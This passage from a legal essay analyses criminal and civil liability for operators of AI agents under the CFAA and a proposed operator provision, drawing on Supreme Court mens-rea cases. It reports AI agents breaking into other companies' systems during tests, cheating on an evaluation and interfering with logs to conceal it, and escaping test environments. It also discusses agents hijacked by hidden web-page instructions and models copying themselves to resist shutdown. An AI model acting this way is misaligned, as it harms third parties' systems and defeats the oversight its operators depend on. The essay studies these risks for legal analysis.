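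But an operator can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that its own agent will do so on a given day. To act knowingly, as the Senate Judiciary Committee used the term in 1986, a person must be practically certain of the result. A company that runs millions of tasks a week might be practically certain that one of them will end in a break-in. A carmaker is just as certain that some of its cars will kill people, and we do not usually say that it knowingly kills them. Knowledge also falls short of the conscious objective that the committee had in mind, whether the operator expects a particular break-in or only that one will happen somewhere. A court could read "intentionally" more loosely, but the rule of lenity would count against that reading, as it did against Amazon.

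Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, agrees that a company should have anticipated such an incident now that others have happened, but doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is closer to what criminal lawyers call knowledge. Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, which would be much easier to prove from earlier incidents. Those incidents would also help a victim suing for negligence, who must show that the company should have foreseen the harm.

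Knowledge gained during the intrusion would be the most damaging to an operator. If an engineer sees an agent moving through another company's servers and lets it continue because the results are interesting, a prosecutor could argue that the engineer has decided to stay. The Senate committee regarded deliberately staying as an intentional crime. Nothing OpenAI or its investigators have said publicly suggests that this happened at Hugging Face.

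### The recklessness theory

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue that prosecutors could do more with present law by using the reckless-damage offence in (a)(5)(B). They think a company could be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it sets a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately turns off the model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. They believe a victim could bring a civil claim on the same basis. An advantage of the theory is that it focuses on decisions people made before the test began, which emails and approvals may record.

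A prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, as well as that he recklessly caused damage. Turning off a safeguard may be reckless, but it is not intentional access to Hugging Face's computers, and a civil claim has the same problem.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which a court applied the CFAA to unintended damage, *United States v. Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021). In *Bowen*, a remote software update had caused unintended damage to a car, and a federal district court in Georgia held that the owner had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. The claim could proceed, but the court did not decide whether Porsche was liable. In both cases, the defendant chose to enter and misjudged what would happen next. Porsche sent the update to its customers' cars on purpose, and Morris designed his worm to get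 into other people's machines. OpenAI, by contrast, did not choose to enter in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI was even reckless. *Above the Law* argues that the test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness, because AI companies routinely reduce a model's safeguards to test its hacking abilities and OpenAI was trying to keep the models contained. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage, though he hesitates to go quite that far. OpenAI did have containment measures, so a recklessness case would depend on whether its staff knew how weak they were. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down their risk assessments before such tests, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence.

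Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider charging these hacks under the current CFAA. He is probably right on the facts known so far. The agents' conduct looks criminal and OpenAI's precautions may look inadequate, but nobody has produced evidence that a person at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. Bailey also was not sure that changing the law would help, since statutes like the CFAA are supposed to apply equally to all technologies.

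### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. It directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to "illegally access or damage a computer". It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

An executive order cannot add to the crimes in a statute, and Alston & Bird point out that this one does not expand the CFAA. Cohen and colleagues therefore seem to overstate its effect when they suggest that companies which test or deploy agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order applies to people who access computers "illegally", so a prosecutor must still prove the offence, including intent. Its passage about agents also fits the Hugging Face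 intrusion poorly, since the models were apparently trying to get the answers to a test.

The order does not appear to have led to charges over the intrusions by AI companies' agents. The FBI had not announced any investigation by late September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). The bureau's director, Kash Patel, told Hawley at a congressional hearing that it should pursue people who created these models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude every company that has reported an accidental break-in. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges against OpenAI by October 13, although California's attorney general had begun an inquiry.

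A civil suit could test the CFAA without a prosecution, but Hugging Face is unlikely to bring one. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI.

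## Who runs an agent, and what "knowingly" would cover

Under the operator provision, a prosecutor would apparently no longer have to prove that anyone meant to enter a computer. According to the public summary, the prosecutor would instead have to prove that the defendant "knowingly" ran the agent. That would be easy if it means only that he knew an agent was running, but nearly as hard as proving intent if it means he knew the agent was breaking in. The provision also applies only to operators, so a court would first have to decide who ran the agent.

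### Who counts as the operator

In the earlier example, an accounting firm's agent logs in to a supplier's website with another customer's password. A clerk at the firm typed the task. The firm bought the subscription and gave the agent access to company email. A software vendor hosts the agent on its servers, using a model that an AI company trained. In everyday English, the clerk, the firm and the vendor all "run" the agent, because the clerk started it, the firm uses it in its business and the vendor's servers execute it.

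Dickinson Wright uses "operator" for the business that turned the agent on, gave it credentials and assigned it a task, and lists the employee separately. Other bills use the word differently. Warner's AI AGENT Act would make providers link each agent to its "human operator's identity", according to CyberScoop, so the operator is the customer. The GUARD Act, a Hawley bill on chatbots that Murphy co-sponsors, mentions the "developer or operator of the service" in the text published by GovInfo, which sounds more like the company offering the chatbot than the person using it. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier liability bill that Hawley backed, covers the liability of developers and "deployers" in separate sections, according to the contents list on Congress.wiki.

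If the operator is whoever types the task, the provision would apply largely to employees, who often choose neither the product nor its security settings. If the operator is the employer, it would apply to the party that decides which accounts an agent can open and whether anyone monitors it. If the operator is the host, a vendor could be the operator of millions of agents working for people it doesn't know.

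The bill's separate rule for developers makes it less likely that hosting an agent is enough to make a company its operator. According to MeriTalk, that rule applies only if a developer "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities. If every developer that hosts its own agents were also their operator, prosecutors could often ignore the developer rule, including its requirement that safeguards be inadequate. But if the definition of operator excluded all hosts, a vendor that packages somebody else's model might be neither a developer nor an operator.

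Dickinson Wright reports that one big AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause may affect who pays a civil judgment, but it cannot remove a company's criminal liability.

A laboratory testing its own model, as OpenAI was, would be the operator under almost any definition. So would someone who downloads a model and runs it as an agent on a home computer, though the developer may be harder to identify in that case. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October thought liability could be hard to establish when several parties had modified an open-source model. A rule aimed at the person running the model would partly avoid that problem.

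"Run" may also imply continuing control. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that AI models might resist a shutdown by copying themselves across the internet. If an agent copied itself to a stranger's server and hacked a bank from there, its original operator could argue that they no longer ran it. Defining "run" to include starting an agent would prevent this argument.

### What an operator might have to know

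"Knowingly" might apply only to running the agent. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the defendant knew the software was an agent and knew it was working for him. Payment records and typed instructions would usually be enough, and the accounting firm would meet the test from the first day it ran the agent. An office might not meet it if an automatic update had added an agent to its word processor without anyone noticing. Nearly everyone else would meet it, so their cases would depend on recklessness.

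A stricter version would require the operator to know that the agent could hack. This would be easy to prove against OpenAI, which was measuring its models' hacking ability and, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards. Against the accounting firm, a prosecutor would look for a warning from an IT consultant, a passage in the vendor's documentation or an earlier incident. Elimu Kajunju's argument to Johnson that companies can no longer plead ignorance is strongest under this version, because it concerns what agents can do.

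"Can hack" could mean that an agent is able to break into computer systems or that it is inclined to. Any agent that writes and runs code probably has some ability to get into a badly protected system. If knowing about that ability is enough, most people who follow the news may soon meet the test, and it will hardly demand more than knowing that one is running an agent. A stricter test would require the operator to have known that this agent, with its access and safeguards, was liable to break in without being told to.

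The strictest version would require the operator to know that the agent is hacking, or to be practically certain that it will. 葉 describes the bill this way, and it resembles Hawley's proposal to prosecute users who knowingly deploy an agent and "allow" it to commit crimes. A prosecutor would need evidence from before or during the intrusion, such as an alert that somebody read or a message telling colleagues to let the agent finish. On the facts known so far, neither OpenAI nor the accounting firm would meet this test.

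### How far courts extend "knowingly"

Courts look at grammar to decide what a mental-state word covers, but they also presume that Congress wants to punish people who know the facts that make their conduct wrong, and the case that best fits AI agents concerns a rifle.

*Staples v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1994, concerned an AR-15 that police and federal agents found at Harold Staples's home. An AR-15 normally fires one shot per trigger pull, but somebody had filed away a metal stop on this one and fitted parts from a military M-16, so it could fire continuously. That made it a machine gun, which federal law required him to register. Staples said it had never fired automatically while he had it and that he did not know it could. The trial judge told the jury it was enough if he knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated, and the jury convicted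 him.

The statute contained no mental-state word, but the Supreme Court still required proof that Staples knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun. Justice Ginsburg, who agreed with the result, described three levels of knowledge the law might have required: that he possessed the object, that it was dangerous, or that it had the characteristics that made it subject to regulation. She thought requiring only the first amounted to requiring no guilty mind. The government argued for the second. She chose the third because only that would protect people from punishment for conduct that seemed innocent to them.

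The majority reasoned similarly. About half of American homes contained a gun, so owning one did not warn people that they might be breaking the law. The Court was also reluctant to infer that Congress had dropped the requirement of a guilty mind for a crime carrying up to ten years in prison. It had been more willing to do so for "public welfare" offences, which typically involve harmful things and carry light penalties. Someone who sells narcotics or keeps hand grenades can expect strict regulation and has to find out what the rules are, but a driver whose car begins to exceed emissions limits between inspections has no such warning.

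Justice Stevens argued in dissent that Congress had left out a knowledge requirement and that the majority was replacing Congress's policy with its own. The majority replied, in effect, that Congress could remove the requirement if it did so explicitly.

Later cases concerned statutes that do use the word "knowingly". In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), a man gave his employer false identity cards bearing numbers that belonged to other people. The statute made it an offence to "knowingly" use "a means of identification of another person". The Supreme Court held that he could be convicted only if he knew the numbers were somebody else's, largely because English speakers would ordinarily read the statute that way.

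*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) involved a foreign student who fired guns at a shooting range after his university dismissed him and he lost his right to stay in the country. People in the country unlawfully may not possess guns, and a separate provision punished anyone who "knowingly" broke that rule. The prosecution had to prove that he knew his immigration status, because possessing a gun can otherwise be innocent.

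The U.S. Supreme Court went furthest in *Ruan v. United States* (2022). Two doctors had received sentences of more than 20 years for prescribing drugs such as opioids outside normal medical practice. The statute made it a crime, "except as authorized", to "knowingly or intentionally" dispense such drugs. The Court applied "knowingly or intentionally" to the exception too, even though the exception came first in the sentence, because the lack of authorization was what made the doctors' conduct wrong. Justice Alito, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, thought this defied "elementary syntax" because adverbs such as "knowingly" most naturally modify the verbs that follow them.

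In *Ruan*, the Court also rejected the government's proposal to ask whether a doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to stay within the rules, which would have made guilt depend on the mind of a hypothetical reasonable doctor. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Court had similarly overturned the conviction for making threats of a man who posted violent lyrics about his wife on Facebook, because the jury only had to find that a reasonable person would see the posts as threatening. Prosecutors can still use circumstantial evidence to prove what a defendant actually knew.

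### Applying the cases to an AI agent

Running an AI agent is ordinarily as innocent as owning a car. If "knowingly" were the only mental state the operator provision required of a human defendant, *Staples* and *Rehaif* suggest that courts would want proof of more than his knowledge that he was running an agent. A prosecutor could reply that agents are more like grenades. That comparison might fit a model that somebody has stripped of its safeguards and set to attack computers, but it fits a dental practice's scheduling agent poorly. Courts would also be cautious because a conviction could mean prison, which Murphy emphasised when he announced the bill.

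*Staples* does not require knowledge of the break-in itself. To convict Staples, the government had to prove he knew his rifle could fire automatically, not that he knew it would do so on a particular day. For someone running an agent, the better equivalent is knowing that the agent is prone to break into computers without being asked. Knowing that the agent can hack is a closer literal match, but almost every capable agent may have some ability to hack, just as every gun is dangerous, and knowing of that general danger was not enough in *Staples*.

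*Flores-Figueroa* offers some support for the strictest version. If we hear that a trucking company knowingly hired a driver who drinks, we assume it knew about the drinking. Likewise, someone who "knowingly" runs "an AI agent that recklessly causes" damage would have to know about the damage. But if we hear that the company knowingly hired a driver who later crashed, we don't assume it foresaw the crash. The summary can be read either way.

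The word "recklessly" makes the strictest version less plausible. In *Flores-Figueroa*, the statute attached no separate mental state to the disputed words, whereas the summary attaches recklessness to the damage. If the operator had to know that the agent was breaking in, requiring recklessness as well would add little. Under that version, the bill would also add little to present law, which may already reach an operator who watches an intrusion and lets it continue.

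What "knowingly" must cover depends on whether the bill means the operator's recklessness or the agent's. If the prosecutor must prove that the operator consciously disregarded a serious risk of hacking, that requirement already protects careful firms, and a court could comfortably read "knowingly" to mean only that the operator knew it was running an agent. This would be the most sensible version of the provision. If only the agent must be reckless, "knowingly" is the only requirement about a person's state of mind, and the cases support making the prosecutor prove that the operator knew the agent was prone to break in.

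The developer rule complicates this argument. A prosecutor could argue that the drafters required developers to know, or have reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and deliberately left that requirement out for operators. A defendant could answer that "knowingly" already includes the requirement. The defendant could also cite Hawley, who, according to MeriTalk, described the criminal standard for users as similar to the one for companies. But after *Ruan*, a court would be unlikely to convict an operator under "knowingly" for something the operator only had reason to know.

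These decisions interpret criminal statutes, and a judge hearing a victim's lawsuit might be less demanding. But in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the Ninth Circuit applied a rule for criminal cases in a civil defendant's favor, because the same words governed both kinds of case.

### What a company knows

The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that tells an AI billing agent to maximise revenue without breaking the law. After some months, the agent starts assigning false codes that inflate what the government pays. The article argues that prosecutors probably could not convict the hospital of fraud, because a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees" and no employee knew of the false codes.

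If the same agent hacked an insurer instead, the operator provision could make this part of the case much easier, because somebody at the hospital surely knows that it runs a billing agent. But if the prosecutor must also prove knowledge of what the agent is likely to do, that knowledge may be split between employees. The billing manager knows that the agent is running, while a security analyst has read that the product tends to break into other systems but doesn't know that the hospital uses it.

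Courts disagree about whether an organization knows everything its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, let the jury treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. In a 2010 civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a contractor's knowledge that way. A court that followed the First Circuit could find that the hospital had the knowledge the Act requires, even though no single employee had all of it.

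A similar question arises when an agent logs that it has found a stranger's password and is about to use it. If the agent is an instrument and not an employee, the hospital doesn't know what the log says until an employee reads it, though wilful blindness could matter if someone deliberately avoids reading it.

### An agent the employer never approved

Suppose the accounting firm has no agent of its own, but a clerk signs up for one with her own credit card, connects it to her work email and tells it to chase overdue invoices. Neither the IT department nor the lawyers know about it. The agent breaks into a client's payment system to find out why an invoice is unpaid.

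The clerk knows she is running an agent. She is probably its operator, unless the bill limits the term to businesses. The firm may be an operator too, because she was doing her job and acting for its benefit. If her knowledge counts as the firm's, the firm also "knowingly" ran the agent, even if its directors didn't know about it. A definition that covered only organisations that deploy or authorise an agent would avoid this result, but it might reward firms that don't ask what their staff are using.

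The firm is safer if the prosecutor must prove that it knew what the agent was likely to do, because the clerk probably thinks of the agent as a convenient way to send reminders. But if the security team has circulated a warning about that product, the firm's position could depend on whether the clerk read it or on whether the court combines what different employees know.

Her manager might discover the agent later, like the results and keep using them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes the civil-law doctrine of ratification. If a business learns of something done in its name without permission and keeps the benefits, a court may hold it responsible as if it had given permission. That could help a client suing the firm, but it would help a prosecutor less, because criminal law generally requires the guilty mind to exist at the time of the act. From the day the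 manager lets the agent continue, though, the firm can hardly deny knowing that it is running one.

### An agent hijacked by a web page

An agent that reads web pages can mistake text on a page for instructions from its user. Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a page that the firm's approved agent visits, and the agent stops working on the invoices and damages another company's database. The attacker intended the damage, so prosecutors could probably charge him under current law if they can find him.

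The firm knowingly ran the agent, and the hijacking does not change that. If "knowingly" applies only to running the agent, the firm would have to rely on another part of the provision, for example by showing that it was not reckless or that the attacker was by then the one running the agent. The last argument is plausible for the minutes when the attacker controlled the agent, but the firm's account and credentials still made the attack possible.

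If the firm must know that the agent is liable to hack, the result depends on how precisely a court defines the danger. Many firms may know that hidden instructions can mislead agents without realising that their own agent could then attack another company. *Staples* supports the firm here, because the Supreme Court quoted with approval a lower court that found it "unthinkable" that Congress meant to imprison well-intentioned owners whose ordinary guns had been "secretly modified" into automatic ones. A hijacked agent is a close parallel, since it may look no different to its owner.

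The firm loses that protection if it learns of the attack while it can still stop the agent. If a security alert reports the attack at nine in the evening, and the employee on duty reads and understands it but leaves the agent running until morning, the firm meets even the strictest version of "knowingly" for whatever the agent does overnight.

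## What "recklessly causes" could mean

If "knowingly" covers only running an agent, most cases will depend on "recklessly". The public summary applies that word to the agent, since the operator must run an agent "that recklessly causes" damage or loss. But recklessness means being aware of a risk and ignoring it, and American law treats software as property, not as something with a mind. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system can carry out a criminal act, such as getting into a protected computer, but cannot have the mental state that the crime requires.

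A court could require the operator to have been reckless in running the agent. It could instead ask whether a person who did what the agent did would have been reckless, or require the operator to have known that the agent would behave recklessly.

### Whose recklessness counts

Suppose the accounting firm takes every sensible precaution. Its agent can open only the invoice folder, a clerk must approve each login to an outside website, and somebody reads the activity log every evening. The agent then finds a flaw in the approval screen, logs in to a supplier's system with a password from an old invoice and deletes some records.

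If the operator must have been reckless, the firm has committed no offence. Hawley's description supports this reading, since MeriTalk and Roll Call both report that his plan would make users liable for deploying agents recklessly. The CFAA's existing reckless-damage offence similarly requires the intruder who causes the damage to have been reckless. On this reading, the summary's phrase is loose shorthand for recklessly causing damage by running an agent. That is plausible in a one-sentence summary, but less so if the bill itself uses the same words.

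If the court imagines a person in the agent's place, the careful firm may well be liable, because a clerk who bypassed the approval screen, used somebody else's password and deleted records would have been at least reckless. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the think tank LawAI, describes a general version of this idea, the "Fictive Approach", under which an AI agent violates the law if a human taking the same action would have violated it.

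This reading is closer to the literal wording of the summary, but it makes the operator answer for the agent much as an employer answers for an employee. That would be normal in civil law, where employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause, even if they supervised them well. It would be a bigger step in criminal law. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that corporate criminal liability in both the United States and England requires a human with a guilty mind. Congress could create an exception, but courts would expect it to do so explicitly.

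The comparison with a person also fits the word "recklessly" badly. When an agent wipes a victim's logs to hide a break-in, the comparison is with a person who would have done so intentionally. This probably wouldn't help the defendant, because under the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute from 1962, proof that someone acted purposely or knowingly also satisfies a requirement of recklessness.

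In the version that 葉 reports, operators are liable only if they know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking harm. This would protect the careful firm, but also most careless ones. For example, it would protect an office manager who thinks her agent may well break into a supplier's system and runs it anyway, because she isn't sure that it will. Her decision is clearly reckless, so Hawley is unlikely to want this version. A court would also have to decide what it means for software to be reckless.

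### How the law defines recklessness

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code contains the usual definition of "recklessly". A person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. The Code is not federal law, and the CFAA does not define "recklessly", but the Supreme Court has relied on much the same definition in several recent cases.

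In *Voisine v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that reckless assaults count under a law that bars people convicted of domestic violence misdemeanours from having guns. Justice Kagan compared a husband with soapy hands, who drops a plate that shatters and cuts his wife, with one who angrily throws a plate at the wall near her. The man who throws the plate uses force even if he only recognises a substantial risk that a shard will hit her. An operator resembles the man who throws the plate only if someone there recognised the danger and started the agent anyway.

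The risk doesn't have to be probable. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the Court held that reckless offences do not count as violent felonies under a federal sentencing law. In the main opinion, Kagan kept the same definition of recklessness and wrote that the risk "need not come anywhere close to a likelihood". Someone who speeds through a crowded area may be reckless even though he will probably hit nobody. An operator could likewise be reckless about an agent that usually behaves well.

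*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) involved a man who had sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a singer. The Supreme Court held that to punish him for making threats, the state had to prove at least that he had consciously disregarded the risk that others would see his messages as threatening. Justice Kagan wrote that reckless defendants "have done more than make a bad mistake". A company has made a mistake if it wrongly believed its test environment was secure, but it may have been reckless if its engineers doubted this and carried on.

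Whether a risk is substantial can depend on how many agents one counts. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of breaking into another company's systems. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 percent. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, so they were not independent and the real calculation would be harder. But a prosecutor could reasonably add up the risk across the whole evaluation if the company decided to run it as one project. An accounting firm with a single agent would take a much smaller risk.

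Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends on what the operator hopes to achieve and how easily it could reduce the danger. Above the Law compares OpenAI's evaluation to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, which isn't automatically a crime. There is a good reason to test a model without its safeguards, because somebody has to find out what dangerous models can do and safeguards might hide it. But that doesn't justify leaving the model a route to the internet unless the test needs one.

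A negligent operator may create the same risk as a reckless one without noticing it. The bill's developer provision appears to require only negligence. According to MeriTalk, it covers developers who "had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. A developer that never considered whether its agent could hack might therefore be liable when an equally thoughtless operator would not be.

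Civil courts often use a broader definition of recklessness. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a prisoner accused officials of ignoring the danger of attack by other inmates. The Supreme Court explained that civil law generally calls people reckless if they ignore a very high risk that is either known or "so obvious that it should be known", whereas criminal law generally requires them to be aware of it. The civil definition would help a victim suing an operator, but a CFAA lawsuit depends on a violation of the same provisions that define the crimes, so courts would probably require awareness in civil cases too. A jury could still infer that the operator knew of a risk because it was obvious.

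### Evidence that an operator ignored the risk

Companies rarely write down that they are ignoring a serious danger, so a prosecutor would usually have to infer this from their actions. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times that the Justice Department already has statutes it can use against a company that has been "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". The current CFAA is poorly suited to such a case because it also requires intentional access. Under the operator provision, the case could centre on the company's decisions about testing.

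Earlier incidents would probably be the best evidence, if the people responsible knew about them. According to Dickinson Wright, a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI alleges that by the end of September developers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which their systems had got round safeguards, escaped from test environments or done something similar. If that is true, a developer that ran similar agents in October could hardly claim it was unaware of the danger. The accounting firm could, because it doesn't see what developers are investigating. An email about a previous incident involving the firm's own agent would be much stronger evidence against it than news stories.

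Switching off a safeguard proves that somebody made a choice, but not that they understood the danger. An IT manager might disable an approval step because it keeps interrupting the accounts department. If the software first warned him that the agent could then log in to outside systems unsupervised, and he clicked through, a prosecutor could use the warning as evidence that he knew the risk. A model without safeguards can do little to strangers from a computer with no outside connection, so removing the safeguards and leaving a connection open looks far more reckless than doing either alone.

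The written risk assessments that Cohen and colleagues recommend as a defence can also help a prosecutor, because they may show that the company was aware of the risk. A memo identifying a weakness in the test environment will help the defence if somebody then fixed the weakness, but otherwise it may be the prosecution's best evidence.

Monitoring matters most if the operator relied on it to make the risk acceptable. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, as Mukherjee and Chang note, but they charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In Arizona, that means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame may fall on the human closest to the machine, however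 little control that person has. Under the operator provision, that could be the clerk whose job is to watch the agent.

An agent can also do a lot before anyone checks on it. Cohen and colleagues cite Hugging Face's estimate of about 17,000 actions in the July intrusion, which took less than two days. A firm that reads its logs every Monday could miss the whole intrusion. Agents may also hide what they are doing. According to Liu, METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. If an agent deceives its operator, the operator is less likely to have been aware of the danger, unless the operator already knew that its agents did such things.

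An operator's slow response may show that it was reckless about the damage done after it learned of the problem. Keith reports that the Hugging Face intrusion raised questions about whether OpenAI acted quickly enough once it discovered what its agents were doing. An operator that learns of an intrusion on Tuesday and doesn't stop the agent until Thursday may have been reckless about Wednesday's damage. The delay can't make it reckless about damage done on Monday, before it knew, although a prosecutor might argue that the delay shows the company had never taken the risk seriously.

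### Anthropic's test incidents

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July show why it matters whose recklessness counts. Anthropic found them by reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement. Two of the three organisations had not detected the activity themselves, according to Cohen and colleagues. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to a misconfiguration that had left some test environments online, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access.

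If the operator's recklessness is what counts, these facts make a weak case against Anthropic. Nothing in them suggests that anyone there knew the environments were online, and telling the models that they had no internet access is consistent with believing it. Anthropic may have been negligent, because it could have checked whether the network was disconnected, and nobody had reviewed the transcripts of the break-ins closely enough. The case for recklessness would be much stronger if an engineer had warned that the environments were not isolated, or if somebody had noticed one break-in and left the setup unchanged. Meta has also blamed a misconfiguration for a break-in during testing, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company that knew of these cases and then ran a similar test without checking its network would find it harder to argue that it had only been careless.

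The result could be different if a court imagined a person in the models' place. An employee who has been told he is offline has a good excuse at first, but if he sees signs that he is inside a real company's network and continues anyway, he may be consciously disregarding a risk. If the transcripts showed that a model had encountered such signs and continued, Anthropic could be liable for recklessness that none of its staff shared. Its lawyers could answer that overlooking the signs is different from understanding and ignoring them, and a court would have no obvious way to tell which the model had done.

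### Objective standards for AI

Some scholars would avoid asking what an AI system was aware of. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that rules which depend on intent could let people escape liability by using AI. They propose objective standards instead. The law could presume that an AI system intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could require reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy or use the system would remain responsible, and using software in place of a person would not reduce the care they owe.

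Ayres and Balkin develop the idea mainly for defamation and copyright. Under a standard of reasonable care, a court would ask how well the accounting firm chose, restricted and supervised its agent, and would not need a theory of the agent's mind. But reasonable care is a negligence standard. A jury could convict the firm because a sensible firm would have done better, without finding that anyone consciously disregarded a risk. Decisions such as *Elonis* and *Ruan* suggest that the Supreme Court would resist reading a criminal statute this way unless Congress clearly required it. The approach suits a victim's negligence claim, and perhaps the developer provision, better than a prosecution for recklessness.

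Mukherjee and Chang take a different approach, which they call operational agency. They accept that an AI system has no guilty mind and use its observable features as evidence of human fault. The system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A court would then map how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, in order to divide responsibility between them.

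In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Because the request was lawful and general, the user can blame the infringement on the system, which cannot be a defendant. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past the system's choices to the human choices behind them, such as what goal it was given and which restraints it lacked.

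Records of an agent's permissions and its logs would both be useful in a case about recklessness, but they aren't equally good evidence. If an agent could send instructions to outside servers without approval, somebody probably chose or accepted that arrangement, and a prosecutor can ask what that person was thinking. A log showing that the agent predicted a break-in doesn't prove that the operator was aware of the risk, unless someone read the log or had seen similar predictions before.

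### Causation

The prosecutor must also prove that the agent, or the operator's decision to run it, caused the damage or loss. The usual minimum is but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), Marcus Burrage sold heroin to a man who died after taking several drugs. Federal law imposes a much longer sentence if death "results from" the drug the defendant sold. Medical experts said the heroin had contributed to the death but could not say that the man would have lived without it, and the Supreme Court held that this was not enough for the longer sentence.

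If one agent breaks into one company, the test is easy to meet, because the break-in would not have happened if nobody had run the agent. But an operator might argue that its recklessness made no difference. Suppose the accounting firm recklessly switches off the approval step, but the agent had already found a way round it. The damage was then caused by running the agent, not by switching off the step. The firm's liability could depend on whether the provision requires the reckless decision itself to cause the harm. A sensible court would probably require that, because otherwise the firm would be liable for a mistake that had no consequences.

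*Burrage* would matter more if agents belonging to several operators attacked the same company. Each operator could say that the servers would have crashed without its own agent. The Court left open the possibility of liability where one cause would have been enough by itself, but an agent that added only a little to the load would not qualify. The victim might separate the costs of the different intrusions, though this could be impossible if it hired one team to investigate all of them.

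But-for causation alone would make people responsible for very remote results, so the law usually also requires proximate cause. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that courts often describe proximate cause in terms of foreseeability, or of the risks that the defendant's conduct created. The Court had not decided the proximate cause question in *Burrage* because the lack of but-for causation resolved the case. Under an ordinary foreseeability test, it would generally be enough that unauthorised access and the resulting damage were foreseeable, even if the operator could not predict which password the agent would use or which server it would enter.

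An operator could still argue that the agent's unexpected choice broke the chain of causation. When a person freely decides to commit a crime, courts often treat that decision as a new cause and blame that person instead of whoever provided the opportunity. This reasoning applies poorly to an AI agent, which cannot take the blame in the operator's place. Lee, Ryan and colleagues at the law firm Jones Walker report in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026) that Stanford's "Phantom Agent" paper also rejects the idea that autonomy alone should create a gap in civil responsibility.

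The agent's choice may also be what made running it dangerous. In Jack Nelson's comparison, a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked can't blame the tiger for choosing to walk out. Alston & Bird (2026) warned in July that an agent may, without malicious intent, pursue its assigned goal by methods it isn't authorized to use. An operator that knew this could hardly call such a method a complete surprise, even if it hadn't foreseen the specific one.

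The accounting firm has a better argument against causation if a human stranger intervenes. Suppose an attacker uses a web page to hijack the firm's agent and make it wipe a hospital's records. The attacker's deliberate crime could break the chain of causation, unless the danger of hijacking was what made running the agent reckless. If the firm had read a warning about this attack and still let the agent browse unfamiliar websites with its credentials, a court could reasonably hold both the firm and the attacker responsible. If the firm had no reason to expect a hijacking, its lack of awareness would probably defeat the charge of recklessness before the court reached causation.

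## Damage, loss and the penalties that could follow

Even a reckless operator would be liable only if its agent caused damage or loss, two terms that the CFAA already defines.

### What counts as damage or loss

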